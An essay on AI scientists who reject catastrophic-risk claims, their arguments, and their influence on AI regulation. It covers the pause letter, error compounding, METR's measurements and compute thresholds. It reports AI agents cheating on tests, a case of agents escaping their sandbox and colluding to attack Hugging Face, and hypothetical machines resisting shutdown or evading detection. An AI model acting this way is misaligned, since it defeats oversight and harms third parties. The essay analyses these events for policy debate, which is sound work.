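# AI scientists who dispute catastrophic risk, and their influence on policy

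## Who are the scientists on each side of the dispute?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all current AI. They now disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign. That autumn, in a post that VentureBeat reported, he wrote of the technology leaders who shared the worry, "I think they are wrong." Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have since had to write rules for AI while founders of the field gave them opposite advice.

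The Turing Award comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, and carries $1 million. People often call it the "Nobel Prize of Computing", as do the University of Alberta's *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award* (2025) and *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, an announcement from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that pays for much basic research. The award appeals to legislators because they all understand a prize given by other experts, while few can judge an argument about how a neural network acquires its goals. Campaigners recognize this appeal too. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduces Hinton and Bengio as Turing Award winners in its first sentence, ahead of the heads of the AI companies.

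ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019) reprints the 2018 citation, which honors Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". The award recognizes their science and engineering, but it doesn't show that their forecasts or their judgment of a bill are sound. It also can't settle the dispute, because there are winners on both sides. It can, however, make LeCun valuable as a counter-expert, an expert whose standing people use in a policy dispute to answer the experts on the other side. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in November 2026 and appealed to "some of the world's leading scientists". An opponent could have cited LeCun in reply.

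### The two appeals of 2023

The first appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released the week before, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, independently audited and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". For the longer run, the letter called for new regulators, liability for harm that AI causes, public money for safety research, and the tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open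 Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures. Bengio signed, as did Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not.

The second appeal, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was much shorter. Released by the San Francisco nonprofit on 30 May 2023, it is a single sentence of 22 words which holds that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Its stated purpose was to make it easier to speak openly about the most severe risks and to show experts how many others took them seriously. This time Hinton signed, along with Bengio, Russell, a US congressman (Ted Lieu) and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the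 most capable systems. The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* notes that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed "but notably not Meta". The statement's brevity helped attract so many signatories, but a legislator who read it would learn only that eminent people were worried, not which measure they wanted, when, or for whom.

The statement covers only extinction, but people debating policy soon needed more precise terms. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, whether or not humanity survives. A scientist can dismiss the idea of machines taking over and still worry that someone will use AI to build a biological weapon or disable a power grid, and many of the bills that followed dealt with such catastrophic harms. Lawmakers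 often identified the models they were worried about with a compute threshold, a rule that applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. That amount is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell are the best known of the advocates of limits, meaning AI scientists who think catastrophic risk is serious enough to justify legal limits on AI development. Hinton is an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2024. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and he has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote that the major risks were "keeping me up at night", and he, Hinton and 22 other experts proposed that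 companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, VentureBeat reported. Russell and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook from which a large share of AI students have learned the subject. Norvig signed the May statement too.

### Ng and LeCun answer the pause letter

The best early record of the opposing case is a public conversation between Andrew Ng and LeCun in April 2023. Ng had co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the online education company Coursera, and had taught machine learning online to a very large audience. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun said his first reaction to the letter was to fear "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and airplanes, but should leave research and development alone. His historical example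 was the printing press. He said that the Catholic Church feared it, and that it did bring religious wars but also spread science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire, he said, stopped it and became an intellectual backwater.

Ng's objections were more practical. He did not believe that competing laboratories and countries would stop, and he thought a law to make them stop would be "really terrible innovation policy". If general human-level AI lay thirty or fifty years away, he could not see what a six-month pause would achieve. He also rejected the comparison that supporters of the letter had drawn with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng said that an engineered virus could escape and spread, and no government could recall it, whereas governments can order companies to shut down their servers. He called an escape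 by AI implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". Both men named problems with the AI systems of the day. Ng mentioned bias and the concentration of power, and said he would welcome more safety research, auditing and transparency.

The line between products and research is less firm than it sounds. Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research, and that whether to stop product development "is a question". The letter targeted that kind of work, so on LeCun's own terms a rule for OpenAI's next model was open to debate, and only a rule for research was wrong in principle. Asked what would make a pause a good idea, he answered that real harm in a small trial should stop the deployment of that product, but never all AI research. That approach makes sense for brakes and seat belts, but someone who fears a first failure too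 large to correct would not accept it. Much of the dispute about human control depends on whether such a failure is possible.

A member of the audience then asked what outsiders should make of it when Bengio signs and LeCun objects, a question politicians would keep asking. LeCun described Bengio as a very good friend with "slightly different political opinions", who sees danger in companies that control a technology for profit. LeCun, at least on that occasion, traced the split partly to politics, which may have given legislators reason to doubt that either man's verdict was purely technical. Politics cannot be the whole explanation, since the two also disagree about what machines will do.

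### Three kinds of skepticism

In that conversation, Ng and LeCun made three different claims, which their allies and critics tend to treat as one. The first is that catastrophe is very unlikely. LeCun gave a "very low probability" to the idea that people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would fail to give it good objectives. The second is that catastrophe is too distant to regulate now. LeCun called the discussion of how to make human-level AI safe "premature", arguing that nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist. The third concerns only the pause, which both men said would do more harm than good by delaying useful tools and the knowledge that makes AI safer.

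The claims call for different evidence and lead to different policies. If catastrophe is very unlikely, a law based on that risk is a mistake now and will still be one in thirty years. If catastrophe is only distant, the law may become sensible as the technology advances, and the case against it weakens with every sign that human-level AI is nearer than the law's opponents thought. Even in 2023, LeCun had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain "in the next few decades". An objection to a particular rule is compatible with any view of the danger. Someone who expects a catastrophe can still think a bill is badly drafted, in which case the natural remedy is to amend or replace it. A politician who quotes such an objection as proof that the danger is imaginary has misread it.

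"Skeptics" is a useful label for AI scientists who reject claims of catastrophic risk, or who discount them so heavily that they oppose rules based on them. The label fits some of the people usually called skeptics much better than others.

**Yann LeCun** is the clearest example and makes all three claims. He is a professor at New York University, spent years as chief AI scientist at Facebook and then Meta, and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* describes as an attempt to get past the reasoning limits he sees in today's models. He has usually accepted that his opponents are sincere. In 2023 he declined to say that the technology executives were lying, and wrote that some were genuinely worried. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was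 not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed bad human design for that year's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked outside companies. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a November post in which he mocked the idea that superintelligence had arrived by pointing out, as he had in 2023, that there were still no fully self-driving cars. He ranks "capture and centralized control of AI" as the first danger, in a remark carried by TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026).

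**Andrew Ng** is as dismissive of extinction risk as LeCun, but he worries mainly about how fear of it affects the law. In the autumn of 2023 he wrote that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that exaggerated risks would let lobbyists win rules that suppress open source. Such rules would affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Ng thinks that companies which have spent billions on closed models want governments to remove this free competition, an instance of regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His view has barely changed. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, notes that he told a US Senate forum the same thing in 2023. He does accept that AI poses lesser dangers. In September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain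 Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he acknowledged that AI brings real cybersecurity threats. A month later, in NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he compared AI to aviation, which engineers made safe by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Much of his argument is about companies' motives, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it has a selfish reason to do so.

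**Melanie Mitchell**, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, has spent much of her career studying how people and machines form concepts and analogies. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) explains how systems that do very well on tests can fail at things any child understands. In a June 2023 debate in Toronto, she and LeCun opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, which Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended. She belongs mainly with those who think catastrophe is unlikely on the present evidence, and she would rather people focus on the harms AI already causes. She does not oppose regulation as such.

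**Arvind Narayanan**, a computer scientist at Princeton, is harder to place because he distrusts both sides' estimates of the risk. He and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI Snake Oil* (2024), have argued that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI, so governments should not base policy on such estimates. This argument does not imply that the probability is low. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they go further and expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people keeping control. They want governments to strengthen society's defenses, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Narayanan's case against particular rules would hold even if his forecast were somewhat wrong.

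**Richard Sutton** of the University of Alberta does not fit a simple division into worried and unworried scientists. He and Andrew Barto won the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards (ACM, 2025). Barto signed the Statement on AI Risk, but Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that AI will in time succeed humanity as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this rather than resist it. He expects something close to a permanent loss of human control and is fairly cheerful about it. None of the three claims describes him. He and Hinton disagree largely about whether the outcome would be bad, and an official who cites Sutton as a scientist who finds AI safe would be misrepresenting his view.

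**Fei-Fei Li** of Stanford led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs used to demonstrate the strength of neural networks in 2012, and co-founded the university's institute for human-centered AI. She often appears in lists of skeptics because in August 2024 she publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. She expected the bill to hurt university research, small companies and open-weight models. She did not call catastrophic risk imaginary, and she later helped to lead the expert group that advised California's governor on rules for the most advanced systems.

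## Why do the skeptics think AI will stay under human control?

LeCun has given the fullest technical argument that people will keep control of AI. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) argued that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, will never reach human-level intelligence. He expected machines of another design to surpass people eventually and told his audience to welcome them. He said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that engineers will choose the machines' goals, and that AI as intelligent as a cat or dog will come before human-level AI.

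If language models are too limited to be dangerous, the rest of the skeptics' case only has to hold for machines that nobody has built yet. Otherwise, it has to hold for products already on sale.

### Language models as a dead end

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and picks each one in light of the text so far. LeCun supposes that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent of each other, and the model can never recover from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

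P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, the model gets 99 tokens in 100 right. An answer of 100 tokens is then correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens, roughly 750 words, about 0.004% of the time. With a smaller e, accuracy still collapses, but only in longer answers. For this reason LeCun called language models "doomed" without a major redesign, and he said so again in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

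Miranda (2026) accepts in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound. The weakness is in the assumptions that errors are independent and that nothing can undo them. MCnad points out in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?* that LeCun himself attached the condition "assuming independence of errors". But a language model rereads its own output before it adds each token, so it can reach a wrong answer, keep working, and replace it with a right one. The probability of error then rises and later falls, as a commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observes, but under LeCun's formula it can never fall.

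Tokens also differ in how much depends on them. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. They give these k key tokens one error rate and all the others a much lower one:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

If 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key, and the error rate is 1% on those and almost zero on the rest, the answer is right about 40% of the time, ten thousand times as often as before. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text however long it gets, a 10,000-token answer is right only about 0.01% of the time, so accuracy still collapses, just in longer answers. To rebut LeCun, Arbuzov and colleagues need the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. They think it does, but they have not measured it, and they describe their model as a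 synthesis of other people's findings.

Dependence between errors can also make matters worse, because a mistake stays in the text that the model reads next and may cause more mistakes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) illustrates this with an error rate that grows by a factor of (1 + c) at each step. If c is 0.01, the rate doubles in about 70 steps, though that value is only illustrative because the paper does not fit c to data. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) also treats a model's inability to take back early errors as the main structural weakness of the autoregressive design. Theory alone does not settle the matter, so it has to be checked against how models have done on long tasks.

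METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives figures for models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. For the newest models, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

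| Model | Release | Length of task (human time) at 50% success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | Faisal |

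The later figures are rough. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite had human timings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite, which is partly why METR built a harder one. Still, no plausible measurement error could make a plateau look like a rise from minutes to days.

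LeCun's forecast went wrong because it assumed that e would stay constant across language models. By his formula, an answer has an even chance of being right at a length of about 0.69 divided by e. The time horizon grew about ninety-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so if tokens grow in proportion to human time, e must have fallen about ninety-fold. The formula may still describe any one model tolerably well, since success does drop as tasks get longer, but engineers have kept reducing e. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, whereas LeCun assumed that models could not recover from them.

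LeCun has since changed his position somewhat. In 2024 he said language models were not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools. In June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he acknowledged that better language models could be one path forward, though "kind of a slow way". He now emphasizes that they lack a world model, a system that learns from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. His startup, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion to build one.

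The evidence supports much of that claim. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends but very different absolute levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). LeCun could count that as support, but the training method could also explain it. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well where a computer can check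 the answer and badly where only an expert can. Designing a test of AI involves no cameras or robots, so the failure shows that language models are better at some tasks than others, but not that the cause is a missing model of the physical world.

Errors compound in world models too. Any imperfect prediction of the next state feeds into the prediction after it, so the model drifts from reality. The blog post *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* raises this objection. LeCun's Harvard lecture listed planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve.

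Even if LeCun is right about language models, that would be little evidence that AI will stay under human control. He told his Harvard audience that human-level AI was years to decades away, and he is trying to build it. If language models stall, the problem of controlling a machine as intelligent as its makers will arise later or at a different laboratory, possibly his own.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

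LeCun thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He argues that intelligence does not come with a desire to dominate, even among humans, and that AI will not be a rival species. This is a fair answer to fears of film robots that hate their makers, but advocates of limits rely on a different argument, which does not assume that AI would hate people or crave power.

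The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so a capable machine is likely to pursue them whatever its makers asked for. He calls this instrumental convergence. Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do so if someone switches it off, so a robot that plans well enough to see this has a reason to prevent it, even though nobody gave the robot an instinct to survive. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis, applies the same reasoning to acquiring resources, becoming more capable, and keeping one's goals as they are. This last tendency could make it harder to correct a machine's goals later, because a machine with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones.

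In a public Facebook exchange in 2019, which Bengio joined, LeCun replied to Russell that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to stay switched on. He added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that a competent one would keep a way to add more safeguards when the machine misbehaved.

In that reply, LeCun accepts Russell's logic but disputes its importance. His reply has some force because instrumental convergence is a claim about which steps would be useful, and a useful step is not always available or worth the trouble. A robot with one short errand and no way to stop anyone gains nothing by planning against its owner. The case for worry grows with the length of the task and the range of the machine's tools, and both have been growing. LeCun also assumes that designers can write the safeguards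 correctly, an engineering claim that needs its own defense.

In a 2024 interview with El País, which Swoboda and colleagues quote, Mitchell said she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, because a machine that clever would surely understand that killing people is wrong. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post about the Toronto debate whose author sides with Bengio, distinguishes knowing what people value from caring about it, two things that the phrase "common sense" conflates. A successful fraudster, for example, understands honesty but does not care about being honest. Mitchell may still be right that training on human writing instills some concern for human values along with knowledge of them, but intelligence alone does not guarantee that concern.

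LeCun also argues that the good guys' AI would police anyone else's. *Munk AI debate* objects that if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI obedient, the policing AI would be unreliable too.

### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun's proposal for obedient machines is a specific design, which he calls objective-driven AI. A perception module first estimates the present state of the world. The machine then considers a sequence of possible actions, and its world model predicts the state that each action would lead to. Two sorts of cost apply to these predictions. The task objective measures how far the final state falls short of what the user asked for, and the guardrail objectives, fixed terms that the machine cannot alter, penalize any dangerous state along the way. The machine searches for the actions a₀, a₁, … that make the total as small as possible:

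minimize C_task(s_T) + Σ G(s_t)

Here s_t is the predicted state at step t, s_T is the final predicted state, and G is the guardrail cost. A household robot told to clear the table would compare ways of doing it and discard any that it predicted would hit a child with a plate. For longer tasks, the system plans in layers. In LeCun's example of travelling from his New York office to Paris, the upper layer of the plan includes getting to the airport and a lower layer covers how to hail a taxi, with guardrails at every level.

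Companies now train language models on examples and ratings of good conduct, and hope that the conduct carries over to situations outside the training. In LeCun's design, by contrast, the check runs every time the machine plans, which is why he calls it safe "by construction". He and Ng both favor comparing AI to aviation because engineers control an airplane's design too.

Russell objects that getting the objectives right is the hard part. His favorite illustration is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and could no longer eat. A guardrail is also an objective, and someone has to state it or teach it to the machine in terms that cover situations nobody has foreseen. Search makes this harder. A planner that compares thousands of plans to find the one that best satisfies its objectives will tend to pick harmful plans that the guardrails fail to rule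 out, or whose harm the world model fails to predict. An airplane, by contrast, does not search for weak points in its own safety margins. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell instead proposes a machine that stays uncertain about what people want, and therefore has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off.

Asked at Harvard how to align machines with human purposes, LeCun replied that people already set objectives for superhuman entities by making laws. Bengio has used the same comparison to argue the opposite. His *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023) likens a misaligned AI to a company that uses loopholes to obey the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Legislatures can close such loopholes one at a time because companies are not much cleverer than their regulators and because a tax loophole does not threaten human survival.

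There is already some evidence of rules failing in roughly this way. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task disallows, to improve a score. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, so the account is unlikely to overstate the cheating. The result does not refute LeCun's design, because GPT-5.6 Sol is a language model that gets its rules in words, while his guardrails would be part of the planning itself. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts affects how often models cheat.

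LeCun's own list of unsolved problems raises more doubt about the design than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The list includes planning with inaccurate world models, learning the modules that compute the costs, and preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain. Until someone solves these problems, "safe by construction" is only the design's goal. *Munk AI debate* notes that in Toronto LeCun denied the existential risk because he believed people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Max Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it. The two positions are closer than they sounded on stage, and differ on whether anyone needs to be made to solve the problem.

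The design also does not cover the systems that companies sell today. LeCun told the Harvard audience that those systems "are not controllable", though he was speaking mainly of errors and offensive text. They do not worry him much because he thinks they are too limited to do great harm. His reassurance about present-day AI therefore depends on the dead-end argument, which has held up less well than the others.

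### Finding the faults in time

Many skeptics would say that nobody needs a perfect design on the first attempt. LeCun expects to align machines by trial and error in sandboxes, which are test environments cut off from the outside world. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who worry about AI risk, quote a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in their survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023). Shah says that systems will fail in ways that do not kill everyone before they fail in ways that do, and that people will learn from the early failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how it will fail, so people should prepare for the worst. That justifies preparation, but it gives no reason to think that the less harmful failures won't come first.

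Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that people would have several chances to stop a superintelligent machine before it could destroy humanity. People would have to build it, let it run without human help in a fully automated economy, give it access to dangerous weapons, and fail to switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a brief version of this argument when he advised anyone worried about a doomsday computer not to build one.

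The philosophers reply that the usefulness of a checkpoint depends on when it comes. They think checkpoints would do little once a superintelligence exists, because it could earn money, persuade people, break into computer systems, and copy itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Before it exists, people would have to recognize that the next model was the dangerous one and agree not to build it. The danger could be hard to recognize, because new abilities have appeared in models without warning and developers understand little of what happens inside them. Agreement could also be hard to reach, since no leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023.

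One of the paper's seven authors works at that institute, though this does not make the reasoning wrong. The argument about late checkpoints is less convincing than the one about early checkpoints. The paper defines a superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, and then concludes that people could not stop one. A skeptic can accept that but deny that such a machine would appear before people had long practice with weaker ones. Recognition and agreement, however, are problems even if progress is as slow as the skeptic expects.

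In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful case that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and the long process of organizations learning to rely on those products. They argue that the last stage is slow for good reasons where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

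Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning to answer the King Midas problem, in which a machine causes harm by following an order too literally. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as fast as possible ignored the traffic laws or stole the clips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put its successor in charge of a factory. They argue that people will give a machine power only after it performs well where less is at stake, and that one that takes orders too literally will fail those trials. They also focus less on a machine's inner workings than on what people let it do. They want companies to restrict its permissions, monitor its actions and install cut-offs, much as companies already guard against careless employees and faulty software.

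The best reply is that a model may pass its tests for the wrong reason. METR found the bad behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol reassuring in one respect, because such obvious behavior is easy to catch. But it warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to escape detection (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that better evaluation can handle. They could be right, but their whole argument then depends on evaluators staying ahead of the models, because trial and error removes only the faults that testers can see. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests in METR's November update, but told MIT Technology Review that much more work was needed for a fuller understanding.

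The argument about slow adoption may also not apply to AI companies themselves, which have strong reasons to use new models at once and do not need to persuade a hospital board. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, also from November 2026, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the finding is tentative and much of the study is redacted. But if the figure is correct, the time for finding faults is shrinking fastest at the companies that build the most capable systems.

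### Two readings of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He thought many laboratories lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity and called such incidents entirely preventable. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blamed OpenAI's management.

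METR published its investigation in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. METR judged that the attack served mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

This finding partly supports LeCun. Nothing in it suggests that the agents were malicious or wanted to rule, and their actions stayed tied to the evaluation they were in. But advocates of limits have always predicted this kind of trouble. Nobody had asked the agents to break into another company, and they did it as a step toward another goal, as the coffee robot might disable its off switch. LeCun's phrase "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" also fits the story of Midas, who was harmed by getting exactly what he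 asked for.

LeCun's reading is strongest on the remedy. Better isolation would probably have stopped the attack, and the kinds of permissions and cut-offs that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend exist for such cases. Swoboda and colleagues discuss the more general argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, so people should work on the carelessness. They reply that one can trace every technological disaster to somebody's carelessness if one goes back far enough, and that knowing this does not tell anyone which precautions to take. Choosing precautions requires studying what badly behaved machines might do.

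The breach also weakens one of LeCun's own premises. He proposed making AI safe through trial and error in sandboxes, but one of the world's richest laboratories ran such a trial and its sandbox leaked. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness in cybersecurity that week as a main reason AI may do the world great harm. Their diagnoses overlap, but LeCun infers that the problem is ordinary and therefore fixable, while the researcher fears that nobody will fix it in time. The breach was one of a string of such incidents in 2026, which gives the researcher some support. However, people have been able to investigate and make repairs after every incident so far, as the skeptics say they will after early failures.

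*Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an opinion column in Perfil, says that LeCun and Bessent agree on the cause of what happened, but LeCun concludes that there is nothing to be afraid of and Bessent that the companies must answer for it. A legislator could fully accept LeCun's diagnosis and still want a law that requires laboratories to build secure sandboxes.

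## Why do they oppose rules on the developers of large models?

A law on sandboxes would govern how a company develops AI, before any customer uses it. LeCun and Ng oppose such laws in general. Lawmakers have heard their reasons more often than the technical case for human control, and can weigh those reasons without an opinion on world models or instrumental convergence.

### Uses or models

Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, compares AI to electricity, which has too many uses to list easily, and distinguishes a technology from its applications. An electric motor is a technology, and a blender or an electric car is an application of it. A regulator can't say much about the safety of motors in the abstract, but can easily list what might go wrong with a blender. Similarly, an AI model in a company's data center is "a piece of math" until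 engineers build it into something. The same model might help a medical device detect disease, where a mistake can kill, and answer questions in a chatbot, where Ng thinks the main danger is misinformation. He would regulate the device strictly and the chatbot more lightly. He would also impose stricter requirements on services with 100 million users than on those with 100, and make the largest platforms open their data to agencies and researchers.

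An advantage of this approach is that the regulators already exist. An agency that approves medical devices has experience judging whether they are safe, but nobody has comparable experience with general-purpose models.

But some of the harms that worry advocates of limits don't involve a regulated use, such as operating a medical device or deciding on a loan. Someone might ask a chatbot for help with a pathogen, for example. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and a person willing to commit it won't apply for a permit, so the developer may be the last party able to test the model for such knowledge and make it refuse. Ng's second measure, reach, doesn't help either, because a model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon.

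Ng writes that ChatGPT can tell anyone how to win an Olympic medal, yet winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think that building a bioweapon would stay hard too. He also expects a warning, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before terrorists could use AI to make new pathogens. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that defense keeps pace. He worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. The cures that Ng expects as a warning could also arrive after a weapon does, because they have to pass long trials before anyone sells them.

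The Hugging Face breach also poses a problem for Ng's distinction between technology and applications. He counts a system as technology, which the rules he favors would not cover, while the company is testing it in its data center and no end user has it. OpenAI's agents were at that stage when they broke into another company. Prosecutors could still apply computer-crime law afterwards, but a regulator of applications would have had nothing to inspect.

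### Counting computation

If governments regulate models, they need a way to pick out the dangerous ones. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

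A developer can work out in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token of training text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released with open weights in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American one.

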